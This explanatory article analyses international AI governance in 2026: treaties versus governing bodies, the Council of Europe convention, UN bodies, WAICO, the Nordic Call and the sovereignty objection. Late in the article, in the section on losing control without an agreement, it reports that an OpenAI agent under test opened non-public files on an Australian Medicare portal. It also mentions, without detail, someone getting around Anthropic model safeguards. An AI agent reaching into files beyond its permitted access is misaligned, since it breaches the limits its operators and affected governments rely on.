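# International AI governance bodies, AI treaties and the sovereignty objection

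## What is the difference between an AI treaty and a transnational governing body?

International AI governance is the attempt by governments to set rules for AI that apply in more than one country. Its tools range from summit declarations to treaties and permanent organisations with staff and inspectors. Most AI law is still national, or regional in the case of the European Union, and no organisation has worldwide power to stop companies from training models.

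An AI treaty is an agreement between states, while a transnational governing body is an organisation. States can sign a treaty without setting up an organisation, and an organisation they join may have almost no power. Whether states should create either for AI is disputed. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", as the trade news site MeriTalk reported. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states jointly halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead safely.

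### Why an international rule at all

The case for international AI governance mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave two main reasons. First, someone in one country can use a model from another to write malicious software or work on a chemical weapon, so a strict domestic law only partly protects a country. Second, a government that expects a strategic gain from AI has a motive to regulate its own developers lightly, and a stronger one if it thinks its rivals are doing so. A shared rule could let each government be stricter, provided that each can check on the others.

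Ho and colleagues say only that international efforts "may" be necessary, and Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, likewise allows that national or local authorities could deal adequately with some AI problems on their own. Kratsios told the Security Council that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. This doesn't address what a country should do about a dangerous model that another country's legislature chose not to regulate.

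Some American documents from the autumn of 2026 also use "superintelligence" where readers would expect "AI". Researchers, including Scher and colleagues, use the word for systems far more capable than people. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it covers a bank's fraud filter as well as the newest chatbot. The order gave the President's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could write into statute.

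In the same weeks, members of Congress introduced bills to ban "artificial superintelligence" in something close to the researchers' sense. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. So Kratsios means AI of every kind when he rejects international control of superintelligence, whereas the bill's sponsors want to ban something much narrower.

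### Texts and organisations

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a covenant, a protocol or a pact can be a treaty. A bilateral treaty has two parties, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. A multilateral treaty has more, sometimes nearly every state. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, started with three parties and now has more than a hundred.

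Governments also sign texts that they do not intend as law. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states made commitments on borders, security and human rights, and specified that the document could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. Commitments that create no legal duty are called soft law. Maas uses the term in this sense for the more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles that various bodies have issued since 2015. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses it more broadly. Under its definition, an arrangement can count as soft if its duties are weak, its wording is loose or it gives little power to third parties, so many binding treaties are soft as well.

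An intergovernmental organisation has members, a budget and a legal existence separate from that of its members. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* defines an international organisation as one that is established by a treaty or similar instrument and has its own legal personality. An example is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which issues technical rules for air travel. Its member states keep most of the power, and it frames many of its rules as recommendations.

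In a few places, states have gone further and created a supranational authority, whose decisions bind governments and companies without each country having to consent again. For example, the European Commission can fine a company for fixing prices even if the company's home government objects, and the company can appeal to a European court.

"Transnational governing structure" is a looser phrase from political debate, with no settled legal meaning. It fits any standing body that can set rules, inspect or make decisions across borders without getting each state's consent every time. The European Commission qualifies, as does the UN Security Council, which imposed weapons inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI inspectorate with far fewer powers than either would also qualify.

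A treaty is an agreement between states, while a governing body is an organisation that states set up, so the two differ roughly as a contract differs from a company. Some treaties create no organisation, as with the Test Ban Treaty, but most intergovernmental organisations begin with a treaty. An organisation can also grow out of a non-binding agreement. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has permanent officials, grew out of the non-binding Helsinki process. It is therefore more useful to sort proposals by which powers states hand over, and to whom, than by whether they call for a treaty or a body.

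### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades any international arrangement on three scales, which can be used to compare an AI treaty with a transnational governing body.

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a commitment binds its parties legally. At the top stands an unconditional duty, at the bottom an explicit statement that the text creates none. In between come duties with escape clauses, and promises merely to "endeavor".
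- **Precision** is the degree to which the wording settles what a party must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, and "do not drive recklessly" leaves somebody to judge.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which the parties let a third party interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules. For disputes the scale runs from plain bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to a court whose rulings bind. For rule-making it runs from a forum where states talk to an agency that issues binding regulations and enforces them centrally.

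An arrangement can rank high on one of the three scales (obligation, precision and delegation) and low on another. The Test Ban Treaty is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority, while the World Bank has wide discretion under loosely worded principles. An arrangement can also move up one scale at a time. In 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a binding but vague framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added exact rules, still with little delegation. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that higher is better, and they treat whether states obey a rule as a separate question.

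A more precise treaty can delegate less power. If a treaty forbids "dangerous" training runs and leaves an agency to decide which runs are dangerous, the agency gains a great deal of power because the word is vague. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime because it wanted to give the court less room. Bradley and Kelley (2008) observe in *The Concept of International Delegation* that precision may be a sign of both strong law and weak delegation. They also distinguish eight kinds of authority that states can delegate, including monitoring, regulating and adjudicating. A state can delegate one kind and keep the rest. They add that the extent of delegation depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on how independent the body is.

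### One rule in four forms

A rule might prohibit training runs above 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) without an outside test. These operations are the elementary calculations a computer carries out while it trains a model, and their total is the model's training compute. The threshold is fifty times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the House bill's restrictions would begin. States could give this rule at least four legal forms. The details below are typical, but negotiators could vary them.

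| Form | Who tests | Who can change the number | Who judges a breach | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A tester that the developer picks, or a national institute | Each signatory, for itself | Nobody with legal authority; other governments and the public can protest | It stops complying |
| Treaty between two states | Each state's own agency, which shares results if the text requires it | Both governments together, by amendment | Each government judges the other | It gives notice under the withdrawal clause |
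| Treaty with an inspectorate | The body's inspectors, or laboratories that they approve | The member states by amendment or, if the treaty allows, the body's governing organ by vote | The governing organ, on the inspectors' report; states decide on most penalties | It gives notice, and inspections end when the notice period does |
| Order of a supranational regulator | The regulator, or a laboratory that it licenses | The regulator | The regulator, with appeal to a court | It has to leave the whole organisation |

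The wording is the same in all four. Obligation increases only once, between the pledge and the two-state treaty, and nearly all the changes after that are in delegation. The recipient of the command also changes. A treaty binds states, which must pass laws or issue orders to bind their companies, while a supranational regulator can give orders to the developer directly. This matters because private firms do most of the frontier training.

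Anyone with honest records can compare a training run with the rule's numerical threshold, but "an outside test" could mean a week of questions to a finished model or months of access to the developer's systems, with or without a pass mark. Whoever interprets the phrase decides how strict the rule is. Under the two-state treaty, each government would interpret it for its own companies, whereas under the regulator, officials whom no single country appoints would interpret it.

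A fixed threshold will also exempt increasingly capable models over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which do not affect a limit measured in FLOP, but better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed. If they halved that number each year, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and so needs the test, would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ in two years and no longer need it. Two governments that wanted to lower the limit would have to negotiate an amendment and perhaps take it back to their legislatures, whereas a regulator could lower it by its own decision. Domestic law often delegates this sort of adjustment, and the House bill would have a cabinet secretary revise the threshold every year. Americans can vote out the president who appoints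 that secretary, but they would have no such power over an international regulator. Abbott and colleagues list an intermediate option, in which a body's new regulation binds only the states that consent to it or do not opt out.

None of the forms in the table has an international police force to deal with breaches. A state harmed by a violation of the two-state treaty may respond proportionately, for instance by suspending its own compliance. With an inspectorate, inspectors establish the facts instead of the individual states, but the member states still have to act on them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

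A treaty can be binding and still be fairly easy to leave. Most arms control treaties copy a clause from the Test Ban Treaty that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice. The United Kingdom took from the 2016 referendum until January 2020 to leave the European Union, which is a transnational governing body, and it could not have stayed in while dropping a single regulation it disliked.

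A pledge is the weakest instrument in international law, but it may have force in domestic law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text under which developers of frontier models should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. No other state is party to it. Arnold & Porter warn that a signatory that breaks its commitments could still face claims of deceptive practice or, if it has public shareholders, an action by the US securities regulator. Non-binding texts can also become binding over time, and the accord itself states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

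American objections apply more strongly to some of the four forms than to others. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, saw value in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" such as deepfakes, though he said the administration had not settled how. A pledge would fit that position, and a narrow treaty between two states might. Kratsios's "global regulator" is clearly the form in the last row of the table. It is less clear whether the objections apply to a treaty with an inspectorate, because a state would consent to it once, at ratification, and international inspectors would then have standing permission to enter its data centres.

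## Which international AI agreements and bodies exist or have been proposed?

No international inspector has such permission today. The two main multilateral treaties on AI are a human rights convention from the Council of Europe, which is not yet in force, and the founding agreement of a cooperation organisation in Shanghai. The UN has two AI bodies, one for scientific advice and one for discussion, and national testing institutes form a loose network. In autumn 2026, a group of political leaders asked for something stronger.

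### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, including to some countries outside Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the European Union and twenty states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Signing a treaty obliges a state only to avoid undermining it until the state ratifies it and takes on the full duties. Only the European Union had ratified the convention by then, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

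The treaty's text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), requires five signatories to ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, because even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October list, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

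Once the convention is in force, parties will have to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They will have to apply its principles to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway declared that it would apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union said it would rely on its AI Act.

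The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security. Most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could train a very large model in its own data centre and study it there for months, and the convention would barely apply. Parties should require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate", but they decide when that is.

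The convention gives little power to international bodies. Its Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have joined, can recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. Each party reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The Council of Europe's existing secretariat does the administrative work. Parties appoint their own national bodies to oversee compliance. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. Further agreements can supplement the convention, as the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone convention, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify them separately.

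### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through a resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty does. The panel has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research and publish an annual summary, which may inform but not prescribe policy. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare approaches. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. UN officials support both the panel and the dialogue, and neither can make rules.

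Accounts of how states voted can seem to conflict because the General Assembly made two decisions. It adopted the founding resolution in 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the forty experts, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. More than seventy of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres used the occasion to encourage outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies, to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He could only encourage them because the panel has no right to a company's test results or unreleased models. The panel would mainly help an eventual treaty by giving negotiators a common account of the risks.

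### The network of safety institutes

Most governmental expertise in testing frontier models is in national AI safety institutes. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first of these in late 2023. An international network of the institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the end of 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

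The network is not based on a treaty and has no inspectors of its own. The institutes run joint tests and compare their methods, which is useful because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they prompt it differently or give it different tools. Joining gives an institute no new legal powers. The British institute, for instance, examines unreleased models by agreement with the companies that build them, and a company that refused would not break any international rule.

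The network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which also produced a ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists twenty-seven countries and the European Union as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and India, but not China. The signatories agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to agree on common thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit ended without any, and governments still have not agreed on when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

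### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest towards a new standing body. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among the other founding members.

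WAICO has twenty-nine documented founding members. Stan (2026) reported the same number in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, published by the technology news site The Next Web on the day of the signing. Some accounts give thirty-eight, but that figure should not be used for the founding membership. It may include countries that joined later or attended the ceremony without signing.

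President Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day as China's answer to a call from the Global South. Its stated purpose covers the development of AI as much as its risks. The founding agreement commits it to the broad aims of promoting international cooperation and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's reports don't mention any power to inspect companies, set binding standards or penalise anyone, and they don't give a budget or staff numbers. On this evidence, WAICO has the legal form of a standing body but is not a transnational governing structure.

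Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the same event that WAICO could become a leading institution. Two months later he also endorsed a Nordic appeal for a different institution, so his government, at least, does not seem to regard the two efforts as rivals.

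### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal on frontier AI on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long and makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

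The leaders want this institution to be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Each verb could have been stronger. UN members would only explore the idea, and the standards might be voluntary. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or just certifying national laboratories or publishing testing methods. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting of states, which would decide what to do.

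Press reports have made the request sound firmer than it is. The Swiss financial site cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. Neither claim is in the English original. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) was more careful, noting that the statement creates no agency, no compulsory testing regime and no technical thresholds. The request for "mandatory" testing is also weak because it is addressed to companies, and only legislators can make a test mandatory.

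Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at launch. Twenty-one signed for twenty countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most are middle powers, states with some influence but no leading AI developer. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France did not sign at launch. Later reports disagree on whether France has joined and on the current total, and both may have changed because the statement is still open to other leaders.

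Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it appeared and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticized it, telling cash.ch that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thought the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion, and by threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

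The Council of Europe convention is consistent with Spielkamp's point about timing, since its first ratification took twenty months. But treaties can move much faster when they have few parties who want the same thing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, two months after three governments signed it. Spielkamp's alternative also depends on jurisdiction, because European and American laws are much harder to enforce against a developer with no staff, assets or customers in those places. Nothing in the Call prevents governments from enforcing their own laws while they negotiate.

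### Paris and Bridgetown

Two further initiatives followed in November 2026. In the month before, the United States and China had also agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and Singapore's idea of an AI convention had begun to be discussed.

On 9 November governments, researchers and several of the largest AI companies backed the Paris Call for AI Security. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These pledges are close to the first two requests of the Nordic appeal, and this time companies accepted them directly. The Paris Call is still soft law, and a company's promise to test its models does not become an international obligation just because governments make the same promise.

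Guterres added a deadline around the time of the Bridgetown summit in Barbados, asking for an international framework on AI within a year. A Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot require states to negotiate one. The word "framework" leaves the legal form open. A declaration within a year is quite feasible, since governments produced one at Seoul after some months of preparation and two days of meetings. Negotiating and ratifying a framework convention by late 2027 would be much quicker than the Council of Europe's process.

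### What the existing bodies can and cannot do

The table shows each item's ratings for obligation and delegation as of early December 2026, using two of the three scales from Abbott and colleagues.

| Agreement, body or proposal | Who takes part | Obligation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; the EU has ratified | Binding once in force, with loosely worded duties | Low: a conference recommends, and national bodies oversee |
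| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | None | Very low: it assesses research |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and researchers | None | None: it is a forum |
| Network of safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU at its launch | None | None: each institute keeps its own powers |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | None | None |
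| WAICO | 29 founding signatories | A treaty, with no reported duties for AI developers | Low, judging by its reported aims |
| Nordic Call for Control | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | None | None |
| Institution that the Call requests | Nobody yet | Undecided | Moderate if it verifies, low if it only convenes |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Governments, researchers and companies | None | None reported |
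| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided |

None of the existing bodies in the table can inspect a developer without its consent, and none can order a company or government to do anything. The convention imposes the strongest obligations, but these fall on states and would reach a company only through national or EU law. WAICO is the closest to being able to acquire such powers later, because it already has a treaty and a seat, but its members would first have to agree to grant them. Among the proposals, only the Nordic Call describes its institution in enough detail to show that it might carry out inspections.

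The European Commission is the nearest thing to an international AI inspector, though the table omits it because the European Union is a regional authority. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, fine the company and restrict the model's sale. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies, although voters in those countries have no say in the Commission's appointment. A developer can largely avoid them by keeping its model out of the European market.

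## What is the sovereignty objection, and how strong is it?

The sovereignty objection is the claim that each state's own institutions should make the rules for AI, rather than an international authority. The American government presses it hardest. It is a strong argument against a regulator that could give orders to companies worldwide, but a much weaker one against a treaty that governments negotiate, ratify and can leave. People who make the objection mean several different things by "sovereignty", and countries without a frontier developer are already losing some of them even with no international agreement in place.

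### The American case

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular peoples. He told the governments gathered in New Delhi that international efforts were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also predicted that policy built around safety would protect established companies and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy. His two options leave out most of the possibilities between a declaration and a world regulator. For example, an agreement between two governments to report large training runs to each other would have real effects, and both legislatures would keep their powers.

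The United States has broadened its objection over time. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he warned that even international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as the Turkish news site Anews reported. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. In the same speech he urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court, as Kelemen (2026) noted in *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, so his objection to AI governance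 was part of a wider complaint about international officials.

The United States does accept some joint international statements on AI. It endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration, along with China and more than eighty other countries, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Trump gave a different reason for staying out of closer cooperation after President Xi visited Washington in late September. According to the Irish Times, he told reporters that America was ahead "by a lot" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This argument depends on America's lead, so it would lapse if China caught up, and it gives Norway or Kenya no reason to prefer national rules. An argument from self-government would hold for a country in any position.

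In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) tried to redefine sovereignty. He opposed the idea, which he attributed to the UN, that every country should own some minimum of computers, data and models. He argued that if forty governments each paid for a national champion, they would get forty weak copies of last year's technology. He instead recommended "innovation sovereignty", meaning "the power not to copy what exists, but to create what does not". He cited 5G mobile networks as a precedent. The United States had no national champion to make the core equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and built the software and cloud services that run on top.

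Two days after that essay appeared, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on technology supply chains. He said governments must dispel "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at WAICO, the new Chinese-hosted organisation. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) also reports his claim that more than twenty countries supported an American declaration on AI opportunity.

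Helberg was writing about what countries should build, and he may be right about industrial policy. But a country could take all his advice, buy American models, specialise in something else, and still sign a treaty on safety testing. His definition also ties sovereignty to what a nation can invent, whereas in international law Belize is as sovereign as the United States.

### What a state has when it is sovereign

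The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of sovereignty in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which allows a government to sign treaties and join organisations. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace settlement of 1648, is freedom from outside authority over a country's domestic institutions. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority and actual control within its territory. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, including goods, people, money and information.

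A state can have one of these kinds of sovereignty without another. Taiwan runs its own affairs with little formal recognition, while some governments with a seat at the UN control only part of their capital city. A state can also give up some of one kind to get more of another. If it signed a treaty letting international inspectors into its data centres, it would be using its legal sovereignty to give up a little Westphalian sovereignty. In return, it might gain some control over dangerous software arriving from abroad, if other states admitted the inspectors too. Kratsios's phrase "national self-determination" covers the Westphalian loss but not the possible gain.

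International courts have long held that a state does not lose its sovereignty by making a binding promise. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the British steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal because it was carrying munitions to Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it, but Germany claimed a sovereign right to remain neutral. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923 by nine votes to three. The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

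This answers the objection that treaties as such are incompatible with sovereignty, but it doesn't show that a particular treaty is wise. The case is also awkward to cite, because Germany had signed at Versailles after losing a war, under threat of invasion.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes went further in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that hardly any state can now get what it wants alone, so sovereignty consists mostly of being a member in good standing of the agreements that govern international life. A state outside them has more formal freedom but less influence. They also thought that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means, and that governments can usually deal with them through discussion and help instead of punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good because most treaties require little that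 states would not have done anyway. An AI treaty that made a developer give up a profitable model would be a much harder test of compliance.

Chayes and Chayes's argument is also weakest for the United States, the country that is most important to persuade. The US has the leading AI companies and can set terms for access to them, so it loses less by staying out of international agreements than Singapore would.

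### Losing control without an agreement

When Kratsios defends sovereignty against an international body, he assumes that states would otherwise keep it. Guterres disputed this in September 2026, when, according to Kelemen, he told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes a similar point about security, objecting that Kratsios never explained how guarding sovereignty would protect Americans from, say, a pandemic engineered abroad with AI's help.

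In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. According to the trade-press article *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* in Biometric Update, OpenAI was still testing the system, and an Australian government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

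Australia's Westphalian sovereignty was intact, because no foreign official had claimed authority over anything there. But it lacked interdependence sovereignty for a time, because software that a foreign company was testing got into Australian government files. A stricter Australian law on testing agents would be hard to enforce abroad, but the government could have secured the portal better without a treaty.

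International law offers Australia a little help. Duties to respect sovereignty fall on states, and OpenAI is a private company, but a state has been held responsible before for harm a private company caused across a border. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and in 1935 Canada and the United States signed a convention to send the dispute to a tribunal. The tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded damages, and in 1941 set limits on the smelter's emissions. The two countries settled the dispute with a treaty and three arbitrators, without a permanent organisation. But everyone knew where the fumes came from, while the source of a computer intrusion is often unknown. Canada had also agreed to arbitrate, and the United States has made no such agreement about AI agents.

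The Medicare case is modest evidence because the harm was small. It supports requiring governments to warn each other of such incidents and investigate them. Two states could agree to this in a treaty without creating an inspectorate.

In the other incident, in June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for eighteen days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could have it reviewed.

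It is harder to call this an infringement of sovereignty. The United States was regulating a company on its own soil, and no country has a general right to another's exports. Foreign governments had the same legal authority after the models became unavailable as before. They had lost a service that their citizens and companies used, and they had no part in the decision.

It does, however, undercut the offer that American officials were making to other countries. Kratsios had promised in February that American companies would build AI infrastructure that belonged to the buyer: "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre, but it is not true of a model that runs on the developer's computers and that Washington can order the developer to withdraw. A country with its own copy of an open model would have lost no access to it in June. Helberg, who published his case against building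 national models in the same month as the directive, could fairly reply that eighteen days without two models does less harm than staying a generation behind for years. He would be right for most businesses, though a health service or a defence ministry might weigh the risks differently.

### Voters and international officials

The strongest part of the sovereignty objection is accountability to voters. Americans can vote out legislators who make bad rules on AI, but not the director of a world AI agency.

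Two American writers developed this argument long before frontier AI. John Bolton, who later became the US ambassador to the UN, asked in a 2000 article, *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, whether Americans had noticed how many decisions were moving out of their constitutional system. His examples were the International Criminal Court, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the campaign against landmines. He also complained that pressure groups that lose at home can try again at an international conference. Jeremy Rabkin argued in *Law without Nations?* (2005) that constitutional government depends on a sovereign state, because law needs an authority that can enforce it and that answers to the people living under it. International bodies usually have no police force to enforce their rules and no electorate to answer to.

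Defenders of international bodies often answer that democracies already delegate decisions to unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers. The comparison holds only partly, because a national legislature can rewrite its central bank's statute but cannot rewrite an international agency's charter on its own, though it can refuse to fund the agency or withdraw its country. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, concluded in 1999 that international organisations were unlikely ever to be democratic. He thought states should weigh the loss of democracy against the benefits of these organisations rather than abandon them for that reason alone.

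How much control voters lose depends on what the international officials decide. If inspectors report whether a training run exceeded 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, voters have no reason to want control over the finding, because it is a measurement. But if the same agency decides how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, it is governing, because people disagree about that for reasons no measurement can settle. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants parliaments to have a formal part in shaping and scrutinising any UN framework. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, Biometric Update reported. Such scrutiny would make officials explain their decisions, but it would not let voters dismiss them.

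National regulation is accountable only to voters in the country that regulates. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live in other countries. By his figures, most users have no vote for the American president or Congress, whose choices decide which models they can use and how thoroughly those models are tested. For people outside the United States, an international agency would replace one remote authority with another, but they might at least have a representative on its board.

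### Mandates that grow

States might agree to a small inspectorate and find twenty years later that they belong to something larger. The International Monetary Fund grew in this way. Governments founded it in 1944 to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates. The Fund survived the system's collapse in the early 1970s, and by the 1980s its loans to poor countries came with conditions on their budgets, subsidies and state industries. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *Rules for the World* (2004), attribute much of this growth to the expertise of the Fund's staff, who came to think they could not repair a country's external payments without reforming its domestic economy.

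A case closer to AI inspection is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its investigators in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. In June 2018 the member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible. The United States voted in favour. Russia voted against and said that the decision went beyond the treaty. A large majority of governments had granted the new power, rather than staff taking it for themselves, but the states that voted against it now belonged to a more powerful organisation than they believed they had joined.

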